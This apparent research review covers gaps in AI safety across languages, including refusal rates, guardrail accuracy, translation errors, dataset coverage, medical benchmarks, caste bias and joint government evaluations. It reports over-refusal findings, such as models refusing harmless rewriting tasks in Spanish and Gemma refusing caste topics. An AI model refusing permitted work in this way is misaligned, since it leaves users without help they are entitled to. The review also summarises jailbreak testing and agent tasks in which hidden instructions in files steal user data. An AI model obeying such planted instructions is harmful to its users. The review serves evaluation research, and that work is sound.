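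A model that already detects harm in Hausa may need only a modest amount of extra training to refuse harmful requests, but one that can't process Hausa needs training on far more Hausa text first.

Developers who lack safety training examples in a language can cheaply translate English ones, but *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) warns that safety prompts can lose their meaning in translation. If translation software turns an ethnic slur into a neutral word, the model learns to refuse a harmless sentence and learns nothing about the slur. The paper, by Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, reviews existing research for policymakers and reports no new tests. It describes a language gap that is still growing in places because developers and researchers build data, tests and safeguards mainly for a few dominant languages.

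The filters around a model have the same weakness. Azime and colleagues tested several guardrail models, which sort requests into safe and unsafe before or after the main model sees them. Nearly half scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. About half the test requests were harmful, so random guessing would score around 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the others tended to block harmless ones. Filters must also handle sentences that mix languages, such as Hindi and English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) notes that such mixing is ordinary in much of the Global South and that filters built for English are rarely tested on it.

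Better filters for these languages needn't be expensive. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters that did about as well as models up to 30 times larger. But the test questions came from the same process as the training data, so the filter would probably do somewhat worse on real users' messages.

The automated tools researchers use to evaluate models can also fail in languages other than English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that one widely used detector of needless refusals works only in English, so the team had to write French and German versions. Azime and colleagues tried an existing multilingual refusal detector that did not cover African languages, and it scored below 70 on F1, compared with over 90 for one they trained themselves. In Akinode and colleagues' study, the automated judge agreed with human reviewers on only 69.4% of the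 Hausa answers. Errors at that rate could easily create or hide a ten-point difference between Hausa and English. Governments that jointly tested models in several languages also concluded that people still had to check the automated judge's ratings (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026)).

### Harmful answers, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 studies found very high rates of harmful answers. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced what it called the first multilingual safety benchmark, covering ten languages. Yong and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 79% of attempts in low-resource languages, a figure that *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) repeats. Deng and colleagues found a rate of about 83% in Swahili for a model from the same period, and harmful answers were roughly three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource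 ones.

Those rates are out of date for leading models. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, by Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, summarises a 2026 retest by Marx and Dunaiski in which recent commercial models had mostly stopped giving harmful answers to single requests of this kind. But in adversarial conversations of several turns, the rate of harmful answers was still 42% to 71%, depending on the model and the language.

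Azime and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison because they made the same requests in English and in African languages. Each scenario had two harmless and two harmful requests, so a model couldn't score well by refusing every request that mentioned a sensitive topic. An automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 2,500 examples per model. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the ten African languages combined.

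| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Writing quality, English | Writing quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.7 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The gap between safety scores in English and in the African languages is 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but 19 for Gemma 4 31B and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini and Gemma, both from Google, had almost the same score in English but differed by 14 points in the African languages, so a buyer in Lagos who compared only the English scores would see no reason to prefer either. The choice of model matters most for organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines to save money, because the three open-weight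 models in the table have the largest gaps.

GPT-5.6 Luna's score may be somewhat inflated because its developer also made the judge. But such bias would probably raise its scores in both English and the African languages, so it is less likely to explain the small gap between them. The averages could also hide a bad result in one of the ten languages.

*LSR* (2026), a smaller study, found much larger gaps in a slightly older model. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The study used only 14 requests per language. The gap between English (about 13 refusals) and Hausa (five or six) is still unlikely to be chance, but Yoruba and Igala differ by only about three refusals, so the order of the four Nigerian languages is uncertain. No independent native speaker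 reviewed the requests.

Google may have fixed much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's problem in Gemini 3.6 Flash, or the requests in *LSR* may have been harder to refuse. The two studies used different requests, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. Someone with API access could test this cheaply by running *LSR*'s 70 requests on the newer model.

### Harmless requests refused

Needless refusals are rarer in the leading models, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four proprietary models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 3,600 answers per model. Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and GPT-5.4 refused about two (0.06%). GPT-4o, an older model, refused about 16 (0.44%). Nearly all of these were in Swahili, where it refused 1.5% of questions, and Zulu, where it refused 2%. It refused none in English.

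GPT-4o refused more often in the two African languages, but in Zulu it still refused only about one question in 50. Wrong answers were far more common. *HealMed* counted only explicit refusals with no useful content, so a vague reply telling the user to see a doctor might not have counted.

Other tasks produce more refusals, and not only in low-resource languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text without the hate, a task content moderators might well want done. The models wrongly refused substantially more often in Spanish. The refused texts were about as long as the others, so length doesn't explain the refusals. The paper suggests that informal or idiomatic Spanish triggered them. Spanish has an enormous amount of digital text, so more data alone may not fix the problem.

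Azime and colleagues tested how well open models label requests in African languages as safe or unsafe. Models that were weaker at the task overall tended to flag more harmless requests. A company that made such a model stricter to catch more harm could block many ordinary users.

### False answers and weaker ability

Bayes and colleagues tested truthfulness directly, using two English benchmarks professionally translated into Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. One was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions on subjects where false beliefs are common, such as health, law, finance and politics. The other was a set of school science questions. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly.

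| Model | Truthfulness, English | Truthfulness, six African languages | Science, English | Science, six African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 45.4 | 94.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 58.1 | 94.9 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 57.7 | 94.9 | 73.8 |
| o1-preview | 82.5 | 69.3 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73.6 | 43.5 | 95.0 | 42.9 |

From OpenAI's GPT-4 to its o1-preview, the gap between English and the African languages fell from 45 points to 7 in science and from 37 to 13 in truthfulness. English truthfulness hardly changed, so the truthfulness gap narrowed almost entirely because the models got better in the African languages. Even so, o1-preview gave a false answer to about one question in three in Amharic and Yoruba, compared with about one in six in English.

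IrokoBench tests general ability in more languages, with 17 African languages and three tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 59.0 in the African languages, up to 28 points below English and 19 below French. Scores were lowest in languages with the least text online, such as Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof.

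*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), later revised to include newer models, covers 15 tasks in 64 African languages. GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher in English than in a smaller set of 14 languages, and Gemma 2 27B scored more than 40 points higher. One of the tasks is detecting hate speech, so a low score on it suggests that a model would moderate content poorly in these languages.

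Developers have since replaced the models tested in all three benchmarks, so the scores shouldn't be used to judge current models. Ojo and colleagues run a public leaderboard where newer models can be added, and they made a cheaper version of the benchmark for this. Azime and colleagues' scores for writing quality are the closest comparison among 2026 results. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13 points lower in the African languages than in English, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 24 points lower. For both models, the gap in writing was several times the gap in safety. A patient who asks Gemini about a medicine in Oromo will seldom get a deliberately harmful answer, but may well get one she can't follow.

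### Gaps that come from the translation

A model may score low in Twi because the test was translated badly. If a mistranslation makes a question meaningless, the model has to guess. Suppose a model answers 85% of a four-choice test correctly in English and guesses correctly a quarter of the time. If 10% of the Twi questions were meaningless, its score would drop by 6 points even if it understood Twi as well as English. Nearly half the questions would have to be meaningless to produce a 28-point gap. Even if every error changed which answer was right, a third of the questions would have to be mistranslated. Error rates that high seem unlikely, because professional translators did the work and a coordinator corrected it. Translation errors could therefore explain a gap of a few points in these benchmarks, but probably not most of the gaps reported in 2024.

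Machine translation is much riskier, as a comparison within IrokoBench shows. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 82.6 on the English originals, but 49.1 when software translated the African versions back into English. The input was in English both times, so most of the loss must have come from the translations. Gemini scored higher, at 58.3, when given the African-language versions directly. A benchmark that relied on software of that quality would count many translation errors as failures of the model.

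Translations are hardest to check in the languages where the risk is greatest. Adelani and colleagues scored their translators' work with a program, which gave most sentences in about 13 languages between 0.7 and 1. Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged around 0.5, but the program had never been trained on them, so the low scores could reflect either bad translation or inaccurate scoring. Only fluent speakers can determine which, perhaps by answering the translated questions themselves. If they also do worse than English speakers of similar education, the test itself causes part of the gap between models' scores in English and in these languages.

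Even a perfectly translated benchmark may contain questions that matter little to speakers of the new language. Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that both of their source benchmarks lean heavily towards the United States and Europe. A Zulu translation could show whether a model repeats American superstitions, but not whether it repeats South African ones.

In a test of harmful requests, a mistranslation can make a model look less safe or safer than it is. It might turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which the model answers and a careless judge counts as a safety failure. It might also turn the request into nonsense that no model could help with, which counts as a success. A difference of a few points between two languages therefore means little until native speakers have read a sample of the requests.

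### What the safety datasets cover

Developers and researchers can only test for harms that someone has written examples of. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* examines 20 datasets used to train or test models in Hausa, Swahili and French. It assesses each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset that covers 14 languages may treat one of them much worse than the rest. For each of the resulting 25 language sections (seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French), it records 31 facts, including who wrote the material, whether native speakers reviewed it and whether anyone can download it.

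They then looked for material written by speakers of the language in six categories of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. French and Swahili each had some in four categories, and Hausa had some in two. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had any native material on self-harm or sexual content. For Hausa they found nothing on self-harm even in translation, so a developer testing how its model replies to a suicidal user in Hausa would have had no existing material to use.

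Some existing Hausa and Swahili datasets are weaker, smaller or less independent than they appear. One dataset used the same machine translation and checks for both languages. Its Swahili policy texts scored 93.30 for quality, but its Hausa texts scored 66.37 and were released despite falling below the dataset's own minimum of 70. One native speaker per language reviewed 20 samples. Akinode and colleagues describe 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contained only 300. Four Swahili datasets that look independent draw on the same pool of tweets, so they don't provide four separate tests of a model.

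Human labels can also be unreliable. Only six of the 25 sections report how well annotators agreed in that language. In one Swahili set, agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this more to the categories than to the annotators, who had to separate "derogatory" from "exclusionary" speech on a scale designed to compare countries.

In the audit, languages with less text online did not always have worse safety data. Swahili had native material on political misinformation, gathered around an election, while French had none. People collected material on the issues that mattered to them locally. The audit covers only three languages, and a single person rated each section, so its severity ratings are open to dispute, but others can easily check which categories are missing.

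Azime and colleagues have since released about 2,000 prompts each for Hausa and Swahili, and warned annotators to expect sexual content and self-harm. These prompts may fill part of the gap. But Grok 3 generated them in English, and software translated them before native speakers corrected the translations, so the prompts may still leave out the indirect ways a Hausa speaker would mention suicide.

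### What developers test themselves

Developers have more staff, data and access than any university and could do much of this testing before release, but few seem to report doing so. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described any safety work in languages other than English. The count dates from May 2025, and the share may be higher now because developers have released many models since. Some developers may also test more than they publish.

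Reports that do mention other languages can still give little detail. A researcher in Kano who reads that a model "was evaluated in 14 languages" can't tell how many requests were in Hausa, whether a Hausa speaker wrote or checked them, or whether garbled answers were counted as safe. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a position paper, argues that safety work in other languages tends to come later and be less thorough than work on ability, with translated data, fewer human raters and less adversarial testing. Three OpenAI employees co-wrote Uhura, so at least one developer has helped to test truthfulness in African languages, but Uhura doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

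*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* recommends more openness from developers about language coverage, along with support for new datasets and research. A useful report on a safety test would give, for each language, at least the number of requests, the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals, and the number of answers that a native speaker read. Publishing these figures would take little extra work for a developer that had already run the tests, but it would also show attackers which languages had the weakest safeguards. A developer could reasonably fix the worst failures before publishing them.

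No developer can test thousands of languages equally well, so each has to choose which to prioritise. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, 2026) sorts African languages into four groups, from "fully ready" for safety benchmarks to "foundational support needed", based on available data, national AI policy, scores on existing benchmarks and number of speakers. This is a sensible guide to where a large benchmark would succeed soonest, but a poor one to where models are most dangerous. Languages with little text and low scores rank as less ready, and safety training is likely to work worst in those same languages.

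Igala would probably rank low, and it had the lowest refusal rate in *LSR*. For a first check, a developer could use 100 requests written by Igala speakers instead of a large benchmark. This would estimate the refusal rate to within about ten points, enough to tell 35% from 90%.

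## Failures that depend on local knowledge

A good translator can make sure that a model's medical advice means the same in Swahili as in English, but the advice may still suit Boston better than Kisumu. Only someone who knows which diseases are common in Kisumu and which tests its clinics can run would notice the mistake. Questions about law, fraud and social rank also require local knowledge. For example, a scam on bKash, a Bangladeshi mobile payment service, makes little sense to someone who has never used it.

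*AfriMed-QA* (2024) shows that the problem can arise even in English. It contains 15,000 English medical questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. The 30 models tested did clearly worse on its multiple-choice questions than on a set based on the US medical licensing exam, which was also in English. The African questions may simply have been harder, and the models are now old.

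Tests of a model's medical advice can also rest on assumptions about how patients live. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a proposal to treat the family as the decision-maker in medical care. A test that rewards a model for telling the patient to decide alone would be wrong in any language for families that make these decisions together.

### HealthBench and the choice of medical standard

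HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria. Most of the conversations are synthetic. An automated judge checks each answer against criteria written for that conversation, such as whether the model recognised an emergency.

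Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), writing from Kenya, argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that this design bases its criteria on physicians' opinions rather than the best clinical evidence, so the benchmark may turn regional habits and personal quirks into a standard. They see more risk in poorer countries, because the benchmark covers little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria can conflict with local guidelines.

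Suppose a user in western Kenya describes two days of fever. A physician used to practicing in a country without malaria might give a model points for advising rest and fluids, while a Kenyan physician would want a malaria test. If the benchmark uses the first physician's criteria, a model loses points for the answer that is safer in Kenya. Developers can also use such criteria as rewards in training, which would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer.

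Having physicians from 60 countries reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The average is about four physicians per country, spread over 26 specialties, so many countries probably had nobody who specialised in infectious disease. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, similarly criticises HealthBench for being written in English and lacking guidelines specific to China.

Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a dated clinical guideline, giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, and letting local context override the general rule. This would make disagreements easier to settle because a critic could cite the guideline, but someone would still have to choose whose guideline to use.

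Later evidence suggests that most criteria of this type are medically sound. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a separate set. It found that authoritative guidelines supported 881 (89%) of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. This weakens the worry about personal quirks more than the one about regional mismatch, because a criterion can agree with an authoritative guideline and still be wrong for a clinic in Kisumu.

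Models have also done well in Kenyan clinics. In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics that used a model in 2024. The model's advice on managing the patient agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, so it is unlikely that models routinely give Kenyan clinicians unsuitable advice. The result is weaker evidence about rare tropical diseases, which few of those patients would have had, and about people who ask a chatbot without a clinician.

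### Africa Health Check

*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models know about African herbal medicine. The researchers searched English-language papers published from 2020 to 2024 and collected more than 100 remedies from ten countries. They kept a remedy only if published research reported results and safety comparable to a standard Western treatment.

They then wrote multiple-choice questions about patients in those countries, using GPT-4o to draft the scenarios. Each question had four options: the right herb, a wrong herb, a suitable Western drug and an unsuitable one. One version gave the five medical models only the four options, so they had to guess. Another added the patient's country and condition. The table gives results for three of the models.

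| Model | Right herb, options only | Right herb, full question | Wrong herb, full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 26.4% | 49.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 39.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | 24.6% | 52.4% | 37.8% |

The full question made the models much more likely to choose a herb, partly because the template asked for a "traditional medicinal herbal plant". But when they chose a herb, they did little better than chance at choosing the right one. BioMistral was almost as likely to choose the wrong herb as the right one, and the two larger models chose the right one 57% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The other two models have identical figures in all four answer categories for the full question, which may be a copying error.

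A second experiment tested whether three of the smaller models rated a Western drug as more likely than a herb when the question didn't ask for a herb. Nimo and colleagues gave each model a sentence about a patient with the treatment left blank, and compared the probabilities it assigned to a herb and to a Western drug. Without examples to guide them, the models gave the Western drug the higher probability in roughly 73% to 80% of cases.

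This preference may not be a safety failure. The paper itself says that defaulting to Western medicine isn't inherently wrong, and that the two treatments may not always work equally well, though it assumes they do. A model that recommends bitter leaf instead of a proven malaria drug could kill someone. The more convincing danger is that a model won't recognise a common remedy, and so can't warn a patient that the remedy may interact with a prescription.

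*TreeProbe* (2026), a benchmark of Tibetan medicine, reports that models that don't know enough about it tend to fall back on either Western or Chinese medicine. An evaluator looking only for Western bias would miss the errors that come from Chinese medicine.

### Caste and religion in India

Caste is a long-standing hereditary ranking of social status in India, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits among the most oppressed. Outsiders can easily miss it because an ordinary surname, such as "Sharma" or "Iyer", can indicate caste. A translator would copy the name unchanged and have no reason to comment on it.

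The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that when researchers asked GPT-5 to complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is", it often answered "Dalit". When the sentence was about who is clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin". In responses to thousands of prompts, engineers, professors and heads of laboratories had upper-caste surnames, while names associated with Dalits appeared alongside dirt and danger, or in the occasional story of someone overcoming hardship.

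Bias is more worrying in a tool that helps people apply for jobs than in a test sentence. An MIT Technology Review investigation, in an extract published by The Living Library, quotes Singha, the first in his family to graduate from college, who felt after his experience with an academic cover letter that ChatGPT had reaffirmed who was fit to write one. The investigation also found caste bias in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think* repeats the investigation's finding that three of ten initial images for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Even one such image is enough to show a problem, though ten are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

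*IndiCASA* (2025) measured several kinds of bias in smaller models, with higher scores meaning more bias. On caste, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored 32.5, and Google's Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 1B scored 27.3 and 17.1. Models often scored about the same on socioeconomic status (28.6 for Gemma-2 9B), and most scored lower on religion (12.3 for Gemma-3 1B).

Gemma models also often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion directly. *IndiCASA* suggests that Google may have trained them to avoid these subjects. Such training would prevent some slurs, but it could stop a Dalit student from getting help with a complaint about caste abuse.

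### Singapore's regional exercise

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead asked people from across the region to look for bias themselves. In November and December 2024, IMDA and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. More than 350 people in nine countries took part (Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025)). They tested Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model (GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*).

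Before anyone tested a model, the organisers and red teamers listed the three main bias concerns in each country, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*. This was the most useful part of the design. The summary also recommends consulting people in each country on what counts as harmful. A remark about a religious minority may be a tired joke in one country and an incitement in another, so a single threshold for harm would misjudge it in at least one of them.

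The analysis used software to group the English answers by topic. People also read the answers in English and the regional languages, and participants gave feedback on the regional-language answers. Human review is slower than using an automated judge, but an automated judge would miss an offensive phrase if it lacked the context to recognize why the phrase was offensive.

A newspaper report carried by Magzter describes the resulting evidence of bias, with offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. The English failures show again that a model can write a language fluently and still misrepresent the people it describes.

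The exercise doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such answers, because the participants were trying to provoke them. It also had no comparison group, such as testers from Ohio given the same models and the same amount of time, so it doesn't show what local knowledge added.

### Who evaluates social effects

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, give the broadest picture of who looks for such failures. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, offensive content and unequal performance between groups. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

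Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the study searched for outside papers on the seven subjects but included developers' release reports whether or not they mentioned those subjects. But developers' reporting on bias also declined over time, and one employee of a commercial developer said in an interview that bias was "not a priority right now".

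Most outside evaluators studied American models, and Chinese models were the next most studied. The study attributes this mainly to the models' popularity. Focusing on popular models is sensible because their flaws affect more people, but it leaves models built for smaller markets with little scrutiny. Outside evaluators could easily overlook a model like UlizaLlama, which a Kenyan health organisation uses to advise mothers in Swahili.

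These results provide less information about where the evaluators live. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as finding that people from the Global South are underrepresented as evaluators. That is likely true, but the study's regional labels refer to the models' developers, and its main results don't count evaluators by country. The study does report that requests to interview developers drew a much lower response from outside Europe and North America.

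The scores can't show whether anyone tested for caste either. They measure how much detail a report contains, so a developer could score 3 on bias with a thorough study of race and gender in the United States. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues say in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* that research on how models represent people has focused on such identities, so they audited GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religion.

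### Whether outsiders could have found the same failures

*Africa Health Check* gives good reason to doubt that local researchers are always necessary. All four authors listed Georgia Tech in the United States as their affiliation, and one was also at Google. They learned about African remedies from published papers that anyone could search for online.

An affiliation is a poor guide to what someone knows, though. Nimo also co-wrote AfriMed-QA, a project with contributors from across Africa. Still, more people with local knowledge, such as a herbalist in Kano, could have spotted some of the limitations the study lists before the models were tested. The study left out French and Portuguese sources and treated each country as one culture, although Yoruba and Hausa healers in Nigeria use different plants. It also left comparison with expert judgement for later work.

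Developers can also pay for local knowledge. OpenAI did so for HealthBench, and Google worked with organisations across Africa on the AfriMed-QA dataset (Asiedu, 2025). A developer with a large budget could probably hire more Kenyan doctors than any university in Nairobi could.

People hired to answer a question may not get to say that it is the wrong question. HealthBench drew on physicians from 60 countries, but Mutisya and colleagues still objected to its reliance on expert opinion and its thin coverage of tropical disease. Having a fifth Kenyan physician write criteria for the same conversations wouldn't have fixed either problem. Singapore's organisers reduced this problem by first asking participants to name the main concerns, and a developer could do the same.

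Mutisya and colleagues needed only medical expertise and a published benchmark to make their criticism. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note that the work didn't require running models, and count the paper among the few documented cases in which African researchers had full authority over how an evaluation worked. Free API credits wouldn't have helped Mutisya and colleagues if OpenAI had kept HealthBench secret.

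The caste tests are the best argument on the other side. Once someone has thought of the sentence about the sewage cleaner, a tester in Ohio can run it on every new model in minutes. The idea for such a sentence may come from using the model for something else, as Singha was doing with his cover letter. Local knowledge is therefore most valuable for discovering a failure, and free chat is often enough for that.

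Timing is harder to fix. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and called India its second-largest market. By the time MIT Technology Review published its findings on caste that October, many Indians were already using the model. A few Indian researchers with access before release could probably have found the sentence completions in an afternoon, but OpenAI may not have needed them. Seth and colleagues, including researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in India, audited an older OpenAI model for the same type of bias. When a problem is already known, the developer only has to run the test and act on the result.

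### When local researchers need access themselves

Local researchers don't need model access to check a public benchmark against Kenyan guidelines, or a model's published safety report against Indian law. Outsiders can do much of the work when the facts are in print, as Nimo and colleagues did, or when a local researcher has already written the test. These tasks depend on developers publishing their methods and on people publishing what they know.

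Consultation is enough when a developer knows what to ask but not the answer. A pharmacist in Accra can say whether a drug is in stock, and a lawyer in Dhaka can say whether a model's advice on a land dispute is out of date. The people consulted need time and payment more than API access. They can also help decide what to test, but only if consultation starts early and they can add their own subjects.

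Researchers need direct access to look for failures that nobody has described yet. This work is hard to plan because each odd answer suggests the next question. A researcher in Lucknow who notices a distrustful answer about someone with a Muslim surname might try ten more surnames, then change the occupation, then switch from English to Hindi. She couldn't do this by sending a developer a list of questions and waiting a month for the replies. Free chat would let her find the pattern, but she would need the API to measure it across several thousand prompts.

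Researchers also need access to check a developer's claims. Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies hesitate to publish results that could hurt their reputation, and a paid consultant may have signed away the right to publish them. If a developer says it has fixed caste bias, an Indian researcher with her own account can test the new version and publish what she finds.

Some research questions require access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models can't buy. Nimo and colleagues, for example, traced how each word in the prompt affected the answer to explain why models preferred Western drugs. They could do this only because the models were open-weight.

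### From a finding to a change

The Singapore exercise is the clearest example of local findings affecting policy. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes Humane Intelligence's work on it, reports that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks and identified problems that the Singaporean government is now pursuing. Singapore is rich, so this is only partly a case of the Global South influencing policy, but much of the knowledge came from participants elsewhere in Asia.

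It is less clear whether the exercise changed any model. Its organisers published the results in February 2025 partly to urge developers to fix their models. Repeating the test could have shown whether developers had done so, but IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, with over 80 participants from 14 countries, on a new subject, leaks of private data from AI applications.

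The HealthBench results come closest to showing a change in a model. One group of the benchmark's criteria, which several physicians validated, checks whether an answer accounts for conditions in the user's region. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o failed to do so in 13.7% of cases, and GPT-5 in 5.3% without extended reasoning and 0.0% with it. Physicians from many countries may have contributed to this improvement by making the failure measurable. But GPT-5 also improved on other parts of the benchmark, such as urgent cases, so these criteria may have contributed little.

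That model's failure rate on this part of the test is 0.0%, so finding more failures will require new questions. Mutisya and colleagues' complaint about tropical diseases suggests where to start. OpenAI could ask clinicians in Kenya to write a few hundred cases, then publish the model's scores on them before and after any fix to show whether local criticism had made a difference.

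## Who designs and who runs shared evaluations

Governments have tried to bring local knowledge into safety testing by testing models together. Since November 2024, the main group doing this has been a network of ten AI safety institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member from the Global South. The group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network's work as strengthening the science behind AI evaluations.

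The network has published three joint exercises. Kenya's part in them grew from reading answers to writing test tasks. But the published reports do not record Kenya running a model itself, so it is unclear whether its institute could repeat the tests or start new ones without the other members.

### The three joint exercises

| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Subjects | Leads | Kenya's recorded part |
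|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of its tests | Three existing benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None |
| Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Singapore, Japan; United Kingdom for a separate cybersecurity part | Judging and analysing Kiswahili answers |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 9 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Singapore; United Kingdom for a separate cybersecurity part | Ten fraud tasks; Kiswahili translation, judging and analysis; some cybersecurity analysis |

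The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept" before the network's first meeting. The American institute ran a knowledge test in 14 languages, and Llama did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Other members gave input, but the pilot report names only the three leads, so it doesn't show whether Kenya had a say in how the network tested the two African languages.

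*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the multilingual exercise in more detail. The organisers took 699 prompts from published benchmarks, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated these into nine languages with software and human translators, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot, its open-source software, and wrote the guide for judging the answers. Staff at each institute then read the answers in their own languages. When a person and the automated judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted.

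On average across languages, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptability in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. But in Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm. The report anonymizes the models' individual results, so a Kenyan hospital or bank couldn't have used this finding to choose between them.

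Kenya's analysts also found failures that a score would not show. Some Kiswahili answers gave part of the instructions and then warned that the request was illegal. One model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Another answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), and the automated judge recorded it as a non-refusal.

The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers) and Telugu (15.0%). The rate was also above 5% in Mandarin, Farsi, French and Korean, but not in Kiswahili. A judge can have a low disagreement rate and still miss many unacceptable answers, because most answers were acceptable, and a judge that accepted everything would agree with people most of the time. In Japan's analysis of 800 answers, the judge disagreed with people about acceptability on only 7%, but it accepted more than half of the answers that people found unacceptable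 (59 of 111).

The July 2025 exercise tested models as agents, which used simulated tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal the user's data. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

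Both models did badly. The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. In Kiswahili they passed 51% and 20%, and the smaller model replied in the right language only 74% of the time. According to the report, these rates should not be compared directly with those from the earlier exercise, because the models, tasks and languages differed.

Two models served as automated judges. The larger one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. Kenya's own analysis puts the Kiswahili rates slightly above those ranges, at 38% and 42%. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

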